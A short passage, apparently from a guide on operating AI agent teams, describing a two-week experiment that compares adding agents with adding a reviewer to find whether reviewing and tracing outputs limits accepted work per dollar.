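These signs can also come from poor records or badly trained reviewers, so the operator should test directly whether tracing is the limit. For two weeks, it could run 20 percent more agents with the same reviewers and the same standard for accepting an output. If accepted outputs also rise by about 20 percent, the system still has room to grow. If the agents finish more work of the same quality but the number of accepted outputs doesn't rise, reviewing and tracing are the limit. If the quality falls, the agents or their coordination are at least part of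 the problem.

The company can then return to the original number of agents and add a reviewer for two weeks. If adding the reviewer produces more accepted work per dollar than adding agents did, the company should spend its next dollar on tracing.
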